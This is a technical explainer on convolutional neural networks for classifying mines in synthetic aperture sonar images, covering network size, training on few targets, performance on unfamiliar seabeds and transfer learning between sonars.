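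The input is a patch of 300 × 300 pixels that records only the strength of the echo. In *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, Blanford and Williams prepared patches for networks of the same family by putting the echo strengths on a logarithmic scale, keeping the top 40 decibels (a factor of 10,000 in intensity) and rescaling the result to run from −1 to 1. This removes differences in overall gain, a signal-processing setting that may vary between exercises. But the scale depends on the brightest pixel, so one very strong reflector makes everything else in the patch darker.

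The patch then goes through four blocks containing eight convolutional layers in total. Each layer has four filters and so produces four feature maps. After each layer, the network replaces negative values with zero. Without this step, successive convolutions would amount to one large filter.

Pooling layers shrink the maps by replacing each small square of values with its average. Many networks for photographs keep the largest value instead. Averaging has an advantage in sonar images because the largest value may be only a bright grain of speckle. The last pooling layer reduces each of the four maps to a single number. The network multiplies these four numbers by weights, adds a bias and converts the result into a probability that the patch shows a target.

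A convolutional layer with f filters, each k pixels wide and k pixels high, has a number of parameters that depends on c, the number of maps it receives:

parameters = k × k × c × f + f

The last f is the biases, one for each filter. Suppose that the first five layers use filters of 5 × 5 pixels and the last three use filters of 3 × 3:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
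| First convolutional layer | 5 × 5 × 1 × 4 + 4 | 104 |
| Next four layers | 4 × (5 × 5 × 4 × 4 + 4) | 1,616 |
| Last three layers | 3 × (3 × 3 × 4 × 4 + 4) | 444 |
| Output | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| Total | | 2,169 |

The total matches the published figure, but other filter sizes would give the same total, so the match does not prove that Williams used these sizes. The pooling layers have no parameters.

A typical late layer in VGGnet has 512 filters of 3 × 3 pixels and receives 512 maps. By the same formula, it has 2,359,808 parameters, more than a thousand times as many as Williams's whole network. Its filters are smaller than the 5 × 5 ones in the example. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of maps, because the formula multiplies c by f. Doubling the filters in every layer of the tiny network from four to eight would raise a 5 × 5 layer from 404 parameters to 1,608.

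Putting several layers in one block also saves parameters. Two 5 × 5 layers in a row cover an area of 9 × 9 pixels and have 808 parameters in total. A single 9 × 9 layer would have 1,300 and would lack the step between layers that sets negative values to zero.

The three networks that Williams trained on phase images in 2018 were larger, with roughly 7,000 to 10,500 parameters by the same arithmetic. Williams wanted their filters to capture patterns with a physical meaning, so he made them large for a CNN. Those in the first layer were 8 or 16 pixels wide, which is 12 or 24 cm of seabed. The networks also kept more information about position, because each reduced a patch to 12 maps of about 5 × 5 values and gave every value its own weight in the final decision. The tiny network averages over position at the end, so its convolutional layers must already have captured any arrangement of highlight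 and shadow. When Williams examined one of the 2018 networks on individual patches, the region where a shadow should fall consistently had a strong effect on the score.

### Gains and costs of a small network

The usual argument for a small network is that it is less likely to overfit, or learn patterns in the training data that do not hold elsewhere. Gerg and Williams had 2,912 target patches for training. A network with millions of parameters could fit these patches by using details such as the texture of the sand in one bay, which a network with 2,169 parameters has less capacity to learn. Williams argued in 2023 that the amount of data a CNN needs is directly proportional to its number of parameters.

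VGGnet is an exception to that rule, since it has millions of parameters and still did well on the same 2,912 targets. It had already learned useful weights from photographs, so training on sonar data only had to adjust them. The argument for small networks is therefore strongest when training starts from scratch.

SERDP-ESTCP, a US defence research programme that funded some of this work to help find unexploded munitions, reports that the small networks generalised well even to objects absent from their training data. It credits both their size and the sonar knowledge used in their design, so the result does not show how much size alone contributed. *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* (2021) describes networks that matched or surpassed a human expert with a thousand to a million times fewer parameters than was usual. Small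 networks also need less computing power, which matters on a vehicle.

A tiny network can represent fewer different patterns than a large one. Each layer passes only four maps to the next, and the final score depends on four averages. If a mine and a rock produce the same four averages, they get the same score, however different they look to a person. A new kind of mine may also differ from clutter in a way that none of the four maps records. The weights then have to change throughout the network. When Williams retrained his network for a new kind of target, it did best with every layer free to change.

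### Training with few targets

With 211 clutter patches per target, a network that labelled everything as clutter would be right 99.5% of the time and would find no mines. Ordinary training could produce such a network. Williams therefore trained the 2,169-parameter network on batches of 64 patches, half of them targets and half clutter. He defined an epoch, one round of training, as 1,000 such batches. With a training set like that of Gerg and Williams, each target would appear about eleven times per epoch and each piece of clutter about once.

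Repetition adds no new targets, so Gerg and Williams varied the ones they had. They mirrored target patches along the direction of travel, as if the sonar had passed the other way. They did not mirror them in range, because that would have put the shadow on the side nearest the sonar, where it never falls. They also cropped the 5-metre patches to randomly placed 4-metre squares, which moved the object within the frame. Neither change produces a new seabed or a view of the mine from another angle.

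Balanced training also makes scores overstate the chance of a target where clutter is more common. If a score of 0.9 is accurate for an even mix, the true chance is only about 4% on a seabed with 211 clutter patches per target.

### Combining several networks

Training on a balanced selection makes the result depend more on which patches are selected. Averaging the scores of several networks (an ensemble) reduces this variation, because some of their errors cancel. To avoid training dozens of networks, Gerg and Williams used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. The complete network then behaves roughly like an average of many smaller ones.

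SERDP-ESTCP reports that ensembles greatly reduced false alarms while keeping detection high. The ensembles combined different network designs and different versions of the same data, such as mirrored patches, separate frequency bands and several views of an object.

Williams's 2018 results were less favourable. His ensemble of three phase networks did worse than the best of the three in four of the five trials, probably because of the weakest network. But the ensemble beat the weakest network in all five, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which network will work best in a new sea. An ensemble cannot correct errors that all its members share, and networks trained on the same seabeds may well share some.

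### Extra outputs

The centre's first networks only classified contacts as mines or not mines. In 2020, Thibaud Berthomier and colleagues at the centre added outputs for image quality, target type and target orientation. *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22* (Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that ran aboard MUSCLE. That version gives each contact an overall score, a quality estimate and separate scores for a cylinder, a truncated cone, a wedge and miscellaneous objects.

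Extra outputs need few extra parameters if they use the same feature maps. In a network that feeds four numbers to its output layer, each extra output would add four weights and a bias. But someone has to label every training target with its type, orientation and image quality.

The quality estimate is the most relevant to distribution shift. A blurred patch can still get a high score, which alone does not show that the image was poor. With a separate quality estimate, the vehicle can discard doubtful contacts, which reduced false alarms off Portugal in 2022 but also lost a few targets. It could also return for a better image. But the network learns to judge quality from training images too, so its estimate may be wrong for types of blur or seabed missing from those images.

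### Detection and classification in one stage

In 2019, Berthomier, Williams and Samantha Dugelay published a design that omits the separate detector, so a mine that Mondrian would miss still gets a score. The centre developed it with France's defence procurement agency and the French mine countermeasures programme.

The design reuses CNNs that the centre had trained to classify patches, but runs them on the whole sonar image. This is possible because a filter can slide across an image of any size. The output is a prediction map, with a score for each position instead of one score for the patch. Several neighbouring positions can score highly for the same mine, so a simple iterative algorithm turns the map into a list of likely target positions.

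The pooling layers determine the spacing of the scores. In Williams's 2018 networks, pooling shrank the image by a factor of 32 in each direction. Run this way, they would give a score about every half metre, or more than 20,000 scores for one image of 50 by 110 metres. If 1% of those were false alarms, each image would contain about 200. When the same networks score only the six or so patches that Mondrian selects, a 1% error rate produces one false alarm in about 17 images.

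The new single-stage design also changes the networks' input. They learned to separate mines from clutter that a detector had flagged, but now they must also score all the seabed that the detector would have discarded. This is a distribution shift even if the vehicle never leaves its training area. It may not do much harm, because plain sand doesn't look much like a mine. In data from the 2022 trials, the single-stage design found more targets than the older detector.

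The more immediate problem was the amount of computation. Six patches, each 4 metres square, cover about 96 square metres of a 5,500-square-metre image, so a network that processes the whole image must process nearly 60 times as much seabed. The centre used eight networks. According to Pailhas and colleagues, MUSCLE's onboard graphics processor could not run all eight in real time while also forming the sonar images, so they ran the single-stage design offline.

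## How much does performance fall in places the classifier was not trained on?

The centre's researchers have tested their networks on data collected in later years than the training data, and the networks separated mines from clutter well in most of these trials. The tests do not show how far performance fell, because the papers give no scores for the same networks on familiar seabeds. An older Canadian system did much worse in a blind test on Australian images, mainly because its designers had set one threshold too high.

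### How researchers divide the images

Researchers test a classifier on images they left out of its training. In a random split, they pool the patches from all their trials and set aside, say, one in five for testing. The test set then contains patches from the same seabeds as the training set. It may also contain the same mines, because MUSCLE can pass a mine several times. If the vehicle imaged a mine four times and one of those images is in the test set, there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) that at least one of the other three is in the training set. A high score may therefore mean only that the network recognises a particular mine on a particular stretch of seabed.

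Holding out whole trials avoids this. If the held-out trials are also the most recent ones, the test resembles a navy's situation, since a navy can train only on past surveys. But a later trial may return to the same bay or reuse the same dummy mines, so the classifier may have already trained on that seabed or those mines.

Splitting the data by location gives a closer measure of performance in new places. In *Deep convolutional neural network target classification for underwater synthetic aperture sonar imagery*, Galusha, Dale and colleagues (2019) tested CNNs with location-based cross-validation, in which researchers hold out one location for testing, train on the others, and repeat until every location has been held out. Performance can still be poor at one location even when the average is good.

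### Five later trials

Gerg and Williams split the centre's data by date. They trained on about 32,000 patches from eight trials between 2008 and 2013 and tested on about 25,000 from five trials between 2014 and 2017.

They compared seven versions of the classifier. Three used a single input: the strength of the echo, its phase, or the power spectral density (PSD), the measure of texture. Another three combined these inputs. The seventh was VGGnet, the network already trained on photographs, which received only echo strength. This table gives the area under the ROC curve for each version on each trial:

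| Version | ONM1 | GAM1 | TJM1 | NSM1 | MAN2 | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.946 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Phase | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.779 | 0.647 | 0.897 | 0.814 |
| PSD | 0.611 | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.885 |
| Strength + phase | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| Strength + PSD | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
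| All three | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.983 |
| VGGnet | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.989 |
| Share of test patches | 0.93% | 1.2% | 9.8% | 28% | 60% | 100% |

Using echo strength alone, the network had an area under the curve of at least 0.981 on four trials but only 0.946 on NSM1. A random piece of clutter scored higher than a random target 5.4% of the time there, compared with 0.5% in TJM1. NSM1 was probably the North Sea trial off Ostend, which had the most clutter patches per square kilometre in Williams's 2018 table. More clutter does not by itself lower the area under the curve, so the clutter must have looked more like mines or the mines been harder to see.

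Adding the PSD raised the NSM1 score to 0.981, and so did switching to VGGnet. But the PSD lowered the scores on ONM1 and GAM1. If each trial counts equally, the average is about 0.98 with or without the PSD, and about 0.99 for VGGnet. The PSD's advantage in the overall score therefore comes mostly from NSM1. ONM1 and GAM1 had only about 230 and 300 patches, so their scores are less certain than the others.

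Used alone, the PSD scored 0.971 on TJM1 but 0.611 on ONM1, not far above chance. Some of that gap may be luck, because ONM1 had so few patches. It may also be that texture helps to separate mines from clutter on one seabed but not on another.

The overall scores can be misleading because they also compare targets from one trial with clutter from another. This is how the overall score for echo strength, 0.984, can be higher than the scores on MAN2 and NSM1, which together supplied 88% of the patches. A vehicle at sea has to tell mines from clutter on a single seabed, so the scores for individual trials are a better guide to how it would perform.

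Gerg and Williams resampled their results a hundred times and found that the gains from VGGnet and from adding the PSD were significant. But resampling the same five trials cannot show how much the scores would vary on a sixth trial.

The training data may also have included some of the test seabed, because MUSCLE imaged the coast near La Spezia in 2010 and again in 2014. The paper says the training and test data were not split by trial, which conflicts with its table of eight training trials and five test trials.

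### Unfamiliar seabeds and difficult ones

The network could have scored low on NSM1 because it had trained on too little seabed of that kind, or because mines there are hard for any network to separate from clutter. Sand ripples, for example, lowered the estimated probability of detection in a survey that Dugelay and colleagues mapped, and they would hide some mines even from a network trained entirely on ripples.

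A simple identity separates these two explanations. Let S(A→B) be the score of a network trained at site A and tested at site B. The fall in its score when it moves from A to B is

S(A→A) − S(A→B) = [S(A→A) − S(B→B)] + [S(B→B) − S(A→B)]

S(A→B) is the score of a network trained at site A and tested at site B. S(A→A) − S(B→B) measures how much harder site B is, because each network is tested on the seabed it was trained on. Both networks in S(B→B) − S(A→B) are tested at site B, so this difference measures how much performance is lost by training elsewhere. If a network scores 0.99 at its training site and 0.95 at a new site, where a locally trained network scores 0.96, then the new site's difficulty accounts for 0.03 of the 0.04 fall. Training on local images would recover only the remaining 0.01.

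Gerg and Williams published only S(A→B), with the early trials as A and each later trial as B. The centre could measure the rest with images it already has. It could train a second network after replacing some of the older patches with patches from one part of the Ostend site, then test both networks on another part of the site. Replacing patches instead of adding them would keep the amount of training data the same, so any gain would come from the seabed.

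### Comparison with a human expert

Another way to judge how difficult the patches are is to have a person classify them too. If an expert also mistakes a rock for a mine, the image itself may be ambiguous. *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* compared its networks with an expert on synthetic aperture sonar images collected at sea, and the networks did at least as well. The paper describes this as the first large-scale sonar study in which automated classification compared favourably with human ability.

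The paper also credits the networks with "strong generalization ability", based on experiments with data from diverse environments and conditions. Good scores in many environments show that one small design can cope with varied seabeds, but not that it can cope with new ones unless the training data left those environments out.

A network can match an expert even when its performance falls. If the network and the expert both found 95% of mines on flat sand and 80% among rocks, they would match in both places, but each would miss four times the share of mines among the rocks. To measure how much unfamiliarity lowers performance, the study would also need the same network's scores on familiar and unfamiliar seabeds of similar difficulty.

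### When only the amount of clutter changes

False alarms can multiply on a new seabed even if the classifier judges each object as accurately as before. Suppose there are m mines and c clutter objects per square kilometre. The system correctly calls a fraction p of the mines and miscalls a fraction q of the clutter. The share of its alarms that are real mines is

pm / (pm + qc)

If an area has 2 mines per square kilometre, and the system correctly calls 90% of mines and miscalls 5% of clutter, it raises an average of 1.8 true alarms per square kilometre. With 50 clutter objects per square kilometre, it also raises 2.5 false alarms, so about 42% of its alarms are mines. With 500 clutter objects, it raises 25 false alarms, and the share drops to about 7%. The second vehicle then has to make ten times as many wasted trips, although the ROC curve has not changed.

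Clutter density on real seabeds varies by about this much. The five trials in Williams's 2018 table had between 210 and 2,070 clutter patches per square kilometre. If each patch were a separate object, about 15% of this imaginary system's alarms would be correct off Patras and about 2% off Ostend.

To get back to 42% with 500 clutter objects, the system would have to mistake only 0.5% of the clutter for mines while still finding 90% of the mines.

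In *Structural Prior Driven Regularized Deep Learning for Sonar Image Classification*, Gerg and Monga (2020) measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which does change with the amount of clutter. Precision is the share of alarms that are targets, and recall is the share of targets found. They also used MUSCLE patches split by date, training on 27,748 patches from 2008 to 2013 and making the test set from 21,181 patches from 2013 to 2018. Targets appeared in 3% of the later patches, so random guessing would score about 0.03.

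Their network also learned to enhance the image and to estimate where in the patch the target lay. It scored 0.954 when trained on all the training patches and 0.908 when trained on a random tenth of them. Without the two extra tasks, it scored 0.928 and 0.874. A random tenth probably still covers most of the training trials, so this experiment measures the effect of fewer images, not fewer seabeds. Removing whole trials from the training set would show how much the variety of seabeds matters. The 0.954 may be somewhat too high, because the researchers monitored training with crops of the same patches they used for the final test.

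Gerg and Monga write that classifiers often raise many false alarms in environments they were not trained on, though they usually still detect targets well. Operators then stop trusting the software and go back to inspecting the images themselves. This is an account of practical experience, not a measurement. Either more clutter or clutter that looked more like mines would produce this pattern of false alarms.

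### The Australian blind test

Before deep learning, *Model-based approach to the detection and classification of mines in sidescan sonar* noted that automated systems that need training produce poor results when the test data differ from the training data. Fawcett and Connors described such a case in detail after entering a blind test in May 2013.

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation supplied side-scan images from REMUS vehicles. The Canadian team had about a week and knew the positions of the objects in 654 training images but not in the 11,202 test images. The test images covered many kinds of seabed, some with heavy clutter or sand ripples, and some of the targets were thin or small.

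Fawcett and Connors adapted a method for finding faces in photographs, which runs small windows of the image through a cascade of tests. They trained 17 stages, each supposed to keep 99.9% of mines and pass at most 40% of clutter. If every stage had done this on the test images, the cascade would have kept 0.999¹⁷, or 98%, of the mines and passed fewer than two clutter windows in ten million.

A real object usually triggers several overlapping windows, so the software counted them. It reported an object only if at least six windows were triggered and the match with a highlight-and-shadow template scored at least 1. The team had chosen both thresholds after trying the method on a few of the test images.

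The entry found 39% of the 388 mine-like objects, or about 151, and raised about 7,000 false alarms. That is about 46 false alarms for every object found. Australia then released the true positions, and Fawcett and Connors worked out what other settings would have achieved:

| Version | Mine-like objects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted entry | 39% | about 7,000 |
| Six windows, no template requirement | 85% | 40,448 |
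| Twenty windows, no template requirement | 70% | 11,555 |
| Window count adjusted for nearby clutter | 70% | about 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Added classifier using 27 features | 70% | about 3,500 |

The template requirement had caused most of the misses. Removing it more than doubled the share of objects found but left nearly four false alarms per image. Requiring twenty windows removed most of those false alarms but also lost some of the objects.

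The adjustment for clutter divides an object's window count by one plus the average count around it. An object with a count of 20 scores 20 on empty sand, but only 4 where the average count nearby is 4. This makes the method stricter among rocks without new training, but it probably also makes a mine there harder to find. Capping the number of detections on each side of an image also helped, because a few cluttered images produced many of the false alarms.

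The added classifier used features of each object's highlight and shadow, along with the outputs of the earlier tests. Although trained only on the 654 training images, it cut the false alarms further, so those images held more useful information than the team had been able to use in a week. Finding 80% of the objects would still have produced about 14,000 false alarms.

These improvements are larger than one could expect from a vehicle at sea, because Fawcett and Connors knew the true positions when they compared the settings. They concluded that a person or a computer generally has to calibrate ATR when it enters a new sonar environment. The 39% does not isolate the effect of distribution shift, because haste and an error in the code also affected it, and there is no matching score for familiar seabeds.

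The same problem could affect the centre's networks. Gerg and Williams's scores do not show whether a threshold chosen on the 2008 to 2013 trials would have worked for the later ones.

### Recent tests and public data

There is still no established public benchmark that tests mine classifiers on held-out seabeds. The centre's MUSCLE collection is in-house, so other groups must rely on public data. *Sonar Image Datasets* (Gomes, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) surveys the public collections and lists one dedicated to mine detection, with 1,170 side-scan images, and two synthetic aperture sonar sets, with 129 and 611 images. The survey found that target recognition lacks comprehensive public data and standard ways of testing, which makes it hard to compare methods fairly.

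*Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used the set of 1,170 images. Its network learned general features from unlabelled sonar patches before learning to recognise mines. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.935, compared with 0.922 for DINOv3, a network pretrained on 1.7 billion images. The network found about 91% of the mine-like objects, and DINOv3 found about 88%.

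These scores apply at best to familiar seabeds. Kwon and colleagues balanced the share of images with labelled objects between the training and test sets, but did not separate them by site. They also took the unlabelled patches from all 1,170 images, including those in the test set. The network could therefore have learned the texture of the test seabeds, though not which objects on them were mines. The test set had only 86 patches, so a single patch is more than 1% of the total. The gap between the two networks is also smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

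Shipwreck researchers have a better test in the public AI4Shipwrecks benchmark, which has 286 side-scan images of 28 wreck sites in Lake Huron. *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (2025) describes its predefined split into training and test halves, which takes account of the sites. *BenthicDINO* (2026) reports a separate score for each of the 13 test sites that contain wrecks. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines of a wreck, divided by the total area they cover.

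BenthicDINO learned its general features from images of natural seabed that contained no wrecks and were taken with a different sonar. It still did better than several networks trained directly on the benchmark's labelled images. A network first trained on photographs scored higher still, but its average was only 0.445. Outlining a wreck is a different task from recognising a mine, so this score is weak evidence about mine hunting. The benchmark does show that researchers can publish a test with separate sites and a score for each.

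For synthetic aperture sonar, the closest candidate is *SCTD 3.0*, released in August 2026 with more than 10,000 image patches. Its targets include cylinders, spheres and truncated cones on mud, sand, gravel and rock. It defines tests in which a network is trained on images from a 240 kHz sonar and tested on images from a 450 kHz sonar, or the reverse. The paper concludes that performance drops significantly across frequencies, scenes and viewing angles, but it gives scores only for networks trained and tested at the same frequency.

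The paper leaves tests on held-out seabeds to later work. Other researchers may already be able to run them, because the files are sorted by sonar frequency and then by sea area and type of seabed. They could train a network on all but one area, test it on the remaining one, and compare the result with that of a network that had trained there.

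## Can a trained network be moved to another sonar or another kind of target?

The centre trained its networks on MUSCLE images it had collected over about a decade. No such archive exists for a new sonar or a newly designed mine. Transfer learning takes a network that already works for one sonar or target and trains it further on examples from another. David Williams tried this at the centre in 2018 and 2019 and tested it more fully at Pennsylvania State University in 2023. Transfer learning gave better results than training from scratch when he had only 50 examples of the new target, but about the same results when he had 1,200.

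### How transfer learning works

A new network starts with random weights, so its early layers have to learn to respond to simple patterns, such as edges and corners, before it can recognise a mine. A network that already separates cylinders from rocks has filters for these patterns, and they may be just as useful for another object. Williams gives the example of tyres and cinder blocks, where features that a network learns from one should help it to classify the other.

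To reuse a network, an engineer first copies its weights. If the new task has different categories, the engineer replaces the output layer, but a network that only separates targets from clutter can keep it. The engineer then chooses which layers to freeze, so that their weights stay fixed, and trains the rest on the new examples, usually for much less time than the original training took. A short run limits overfitting because the weights stay close to values that worked on a larger dataset.

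Freezing layers leaves fewer weights to learn from the new examples. With the filter sizes assumed earlier for Williams's 2,169-parameter network, freezing the first four convolutional layers would leave 853 parameters to train. Freezing all eight would leave five, the four weights and one bias of the output layer. Training could then change only how much each of the network's four final averages counts towards the score.

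### From mines to unexploded munitions

Williams presented *Convolutional neural network transfer learning for underwater object classification* at a conference in Lerici in September 2018. In *Transfer Learning with SAS-Image Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Underwater Target Classification* (2019), he took networks he had designed and trained to classify mines and applied them to unexploded munitions. The sonars used for the two tasks also differed in frequency band and resolution. The transferred networks did better than networks trained from scratch on the limited munitions data. Williams considered it essential that the original networks had been designed for sonar. The abstract gives neither scores nor the number of examples, so it does not show how large the advantage was.

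According to SERDP-ESTCP, the US organisation that funded this research, more than 400 American underwater sites may contain munitions, over an area of more than 10 million acres (about 40,000 square kilometres). Richardson and Bradley (2022), in *SERDP/ESTCP Munitions Response Program*, write that training data for munitions classifiers are difficult and costly to collect at sea. Navies had already collected many sonar images while hunting mines, and the project tested whether networks could use them.

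Munitions are a hard test of transfer. Those at American sites are mostly thick-walled projectiles and mortars, which are much smaller than a typical sea mine. In an image with 1.5 cm pixels, a shell 15 cm wide would span 10 pixels, while a mine half a metre wide would span 33. Many munitions are also buried, and high-frequency sonars like MUSCLE's mostly miss buried objects, so a network trained on images from these sonars could help with only some of the munitions at a site.

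The first phase of the project successfully transferred networks to new targets and to new sonars using data from the sea, but SERDP-ESTCP's summary includes no scores. A second phase was meant to last four years but stopped after one, when Williams changed employers. He resumed the work at Penn State and is expected to complete it in 2026. SERDP-ESTCP's *Advanced Sonar-Based Deep Learning for Underwater UXO Remediation* describes new algorithms that use three-dimensional data from two sonars, including the Sediment Volume Search Sonar, which was built to find buried munitions. Success with these data would be weak evidence that a mine classifier can be moved between two high-frequency imaging sonars.

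### The 2023 experiments

Williams's 2023 paper gives the most detailed public account of transfer between such sonars. It used two unnamed synthetic aperture sonars, α and β, which both worked above 100 kHz and had roughly similar resolution. The original targets were three geometric shapes, and the new target was a rectangular cuboid.

Williams first trained the 2,169-parameter network for 100 epochs to find the three shapes in images from sonar α. (An epoch was 1,000 batches of 64 patches, half of them targets.) He then changed the target, the sonar or both, and compared further training with training a new network from scratch:

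| What changed | Cuboid examples | Further training | Training from scratch | Which found cuboids better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuboids added to the targets | 1,213 | 20 epochs | 100 epochs | About equal |
| Cuboids added, few examples | 50 | 0.3 epochs | 1 epoch | Further training |
| Cuboids became the only target | 1,213 | 1 epoch | 20 epochs | About equal |
| Sonar changed from α to β | 1,200 | 50 epochs | 50 epochs | About equal |
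| Sonar changed, few examples | 50 | 0.4 epochs | 20 epochs | Further training |
| Sonar and target changed together | 50 | 3 epochs | – | – |

Williams plotted the results as curves and described the differences in the text without giving scores. The training times are those that produced the largest area under the ROC curve.

**Adding a target.** Williams trained the network further on 1,213 cuboid examples together with the three original shapes. He tried freezing from none to all eight of the convolutional layers, starting with those nearest the input, and found that freezing none worked best. Engineers usually freeze most layers of a network with millions of parameters, but this one was so small that freezing saved little training time and removed flexibility it needed.

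The network learned to find cuboids without getting worse at finding the three shapes. It reached about the same accuracy as a network trained from scratch, in a fifth of the time. But the original network took 100 epochs to train, so this saves time only for someone who already has a trained network.

With 50 cuboid examples, further training gave better accuracy and took less time. This time Williams left the three old shapes out of the further training and reported only how well the network found cuboids, so the experiment does not show whether the network could still find the old shapes. A navy adding a new mine to its list would need to test the network on both the old and new targets.

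**Replacing a target.** Williams also relabelled the three shapes as clutter and made the cuboid the only target. The network needed only one epoch to "unlearn" the old targets. This could be useful if a network kept raising alarms over a harmless object it had once learned to find. It also shows how fast a small network can lose an ability, although here the training data explicitly labelled the old targets as clutter. Leaving them out of the training data would probably do less damage.

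**Changing the sonar.** Williams took the network that had learned both the three shapes and the cuboids from sonar α and trained it further using only images from sonar β, with cuboids as the target. Its performance on β improved, so training on α alone had not been enough to get the best performance on the new sonar.

With 1,200 cuboid examples, training the old network further had no clear advantage over training a new one from scratch, and both approaches needed 50 epochs. With 50 examples, further training did much better than starting from scratch, but not as well as it had with 1,200. Williams could not test whether the network still recognised the three original shapes on sonar β, because the data from that sonar had no examples of them.

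The last experiment changed both the sonar and the kind of target. The network had never trained on cuboids and had to learn them from 50 examples, all from sonar β. Further training helped, but Williams got better results by first teaching the network cuboids with α images and then moving it to β.

This result may be due to extra data rather than the order of the steps. The network trained in two steps had 1,213 cuboid examples from α as well as 50 from β, while the other had only the 50. The comparison shows that images of the new target from an old sonar are worth using, but there will be none if the old sonar went out of service before the new mine appeared.

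### Limits of the comparison

Williams described one training set and one test set for each sonar, so he probably used the test images to choose the best training time, which would make all the results look somewhat better than they would in practice. This matters most with 50 examples, because the best training time varied so much. For a network trained from scratch, it was 1 epoch for sonar α and 20 for sonar β. In 0.3 epochs, the network processed each of the 50 cuboid patches about 190 times. A navy with only 50 examples would have to set some aside to decide when to stop training. If it set aside ten, each mistake would change the measured detection rate by 10 percentage points.

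The paper also leaves out the obvious alternative of training one network on the old and new images together from the start. When Williams trained a network from scratch for sonar β, he used only β images. For a navy that still had its old images, combining the two sets might work as well as transfer with 50 new examples, and it would keep the old targets in the training data.

The results also may not carry over to a different seabed. Williams divided each sonar's images into separate training and test sets but does not say that the two sets came from different places. If they did not, the results are too optimistic for a navy that trains a network on images from one bay and hunts mines in another.

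### How similar the sonars must be

The two sonars had similar frequencies and resolutions, and Williams also formed the images from both with the same software, starting from the raw echoes. A navy's own software might scale brightness differently or leave more blur, which would add to the difference between sonars. Forming the images again with common software removes this added difference, but only if the navy has kept the raw data. Resizing the images can give a mine the same width in pixels on both sonars, but it cannot restore detail that the coarser sonar never recorded.

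Williams left open whether a network could move between a side-scan sonar and a synthetic aperture sonar. Research at the German Aerospace Center shows that poorly chosen pre-training data can make a network perform worse. In *Selection of Pre-training Datasets for Sonar Image Classification*, Steiniger, Quinones Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) pre-trained networks on several kinds of images, then trained them on side-scan images of tyres, rocks, cylinders, wrecks and plain seabed. They had only 129 sonar patches for training and 1,486 for testing.

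In an earlier version of the study, Steiniger and colleagues reported results for a small network with three convolutional layers. The score is the average F1 over the five categories:

| Images used before the sonar images | Score on sonar |
|---|---|
| None | 0.429 |
| Fetal ultrasound | 0.491 |
| Colour photographs | 0.439 |
| The same photographs in grey | 0.379 |
| Radar images of ships | 0.367 |
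| Hand X-rays | 0.302 |
| Lowest-scoring set | 0.199 |

Earlier training raised the score with only two of the datasets in the table, and photographs raised it only slightly. In the 2025 version, the researchers also tested larger networks. The best of these, ResNet-101, scored 0.371 when trained from scratch but 0.271 when it started with weights learned from photographs. VGGnet did well on MUSCLE images after training on photographs, but it had far more sonar images to learn from.

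Steiniger and colleagues also tried to predict which images would help by measuring how far each set lay from the sonar images in a two-dimensional map. One method placed the colour photographs closest, ahead of the radar and ultrasound images, but ultrasound gave the best result. The sets also differed in size, and two of the worst performers had fewer than a thousand training images each. Engineers therefore have no dependable way to tell from the images alone whether another sonar is similar enough. They have to try the transfer and test it on labelled images from the new sonar.

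### What an allied navy would still have to collect

In 2019, Dugelay and colleagues saw "promising opportunities" to transfer the centre's networks to "similar, but distinct" sonars belonging to NATO nations. They cited Williams's 2018 and 2019 papers as evidence that networks trained on MUSCLE images could work with other sensors. The centre was also working with individual nations to adapt its algorithms to their systems.

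The 2023 experiments support this view if the sonars produce similar images and the navy can train the network further. They do not show that a navy could install one of the centre's networks and immediately start hunting mines. None of the experiments is identified as a test of MUSCLE. They cover only the classifier, so a navy would also have to check the detector's thresholds on its own sonar.

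One sea trial can realistically produce fifty target examples. In Williams's 2018 data, each of the centre's five trials between 2014 and 2017 produced at least 52 target patches. Together they produced 927, fewer than the 1,200 with which training from scratch did equally well. Transfer could therefore save a navy several trials. Williams did not establish the smallest number of examples that would work, or the number at which transfer stops being useful.

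A vehicle could collect fifty patches from only five dummy mines by passing each one ten times, on different headings and at different ranges. The network would then learn several views of each dummy, but on only one seabed. The dummies should include every type of mine that matters to the navy, because nobody has shown that a network retrained on cuboids from a new sonar can still find cylinders.

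The navy also needs clutter from its own sonar. Williams limited the number of cuboids in his experiments but not the number of clutter patches. Clutter is easy to collect because the detector flags so much of it, but somebody has to check that it contains no targets.

At five seconds per patch, labelling the roughly 46,900 patches from the Ostend trial would take a person 65 hours. Bryan, Haines and Hunter, in *Automatic recognition of underwater munitions from multi-view sonar surveys*, also identify labelling as the slow and error-prone step, because a vehicle can collect images much faster than people can label them.

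In the 2023 experiments, people labelled the patches by eye, which Williams called "operator truth". Scoring the network against these labels measures how well it agrees with a person. If a cuboid looked like a rock, the person may have labelled it as clutter, and the network would then have scored well for making the same mistake. A trial with dummy mines at recorded positions avoids some of these errors, because the trial team can label the dummies from their positions. Experienced sonar operators can check the other patches, and divers or a vehicle with a camera could inspect the doubtful ones.

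The centre still collects data at sea for new sonars. According to CMRE, its SEPIEX25 trial in 2025 gathered data to help new sonar technologies recognise mines automatically.

### Sharing sonar data between navies

The owner of a trained network could give it to a navy while keeping the sonar images used to train it private. Williams's network would take up less than 9 kilobytes at four bytes per parameter. Without the images, however, the navy could not mix the old targets into further training, as Williams did when he added cuboids with 1,213 examples. It would have to collect its own examples of the old targets or risk the network losing its ability to find them.

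The two navies could solve this problem by sharing the images, if both could read the same files. In 2025 the centre's mine-warfare programme was developing a standard NATO format for exchanging sonar data. The centre's annual report names the format but does not specify what a file will contain.

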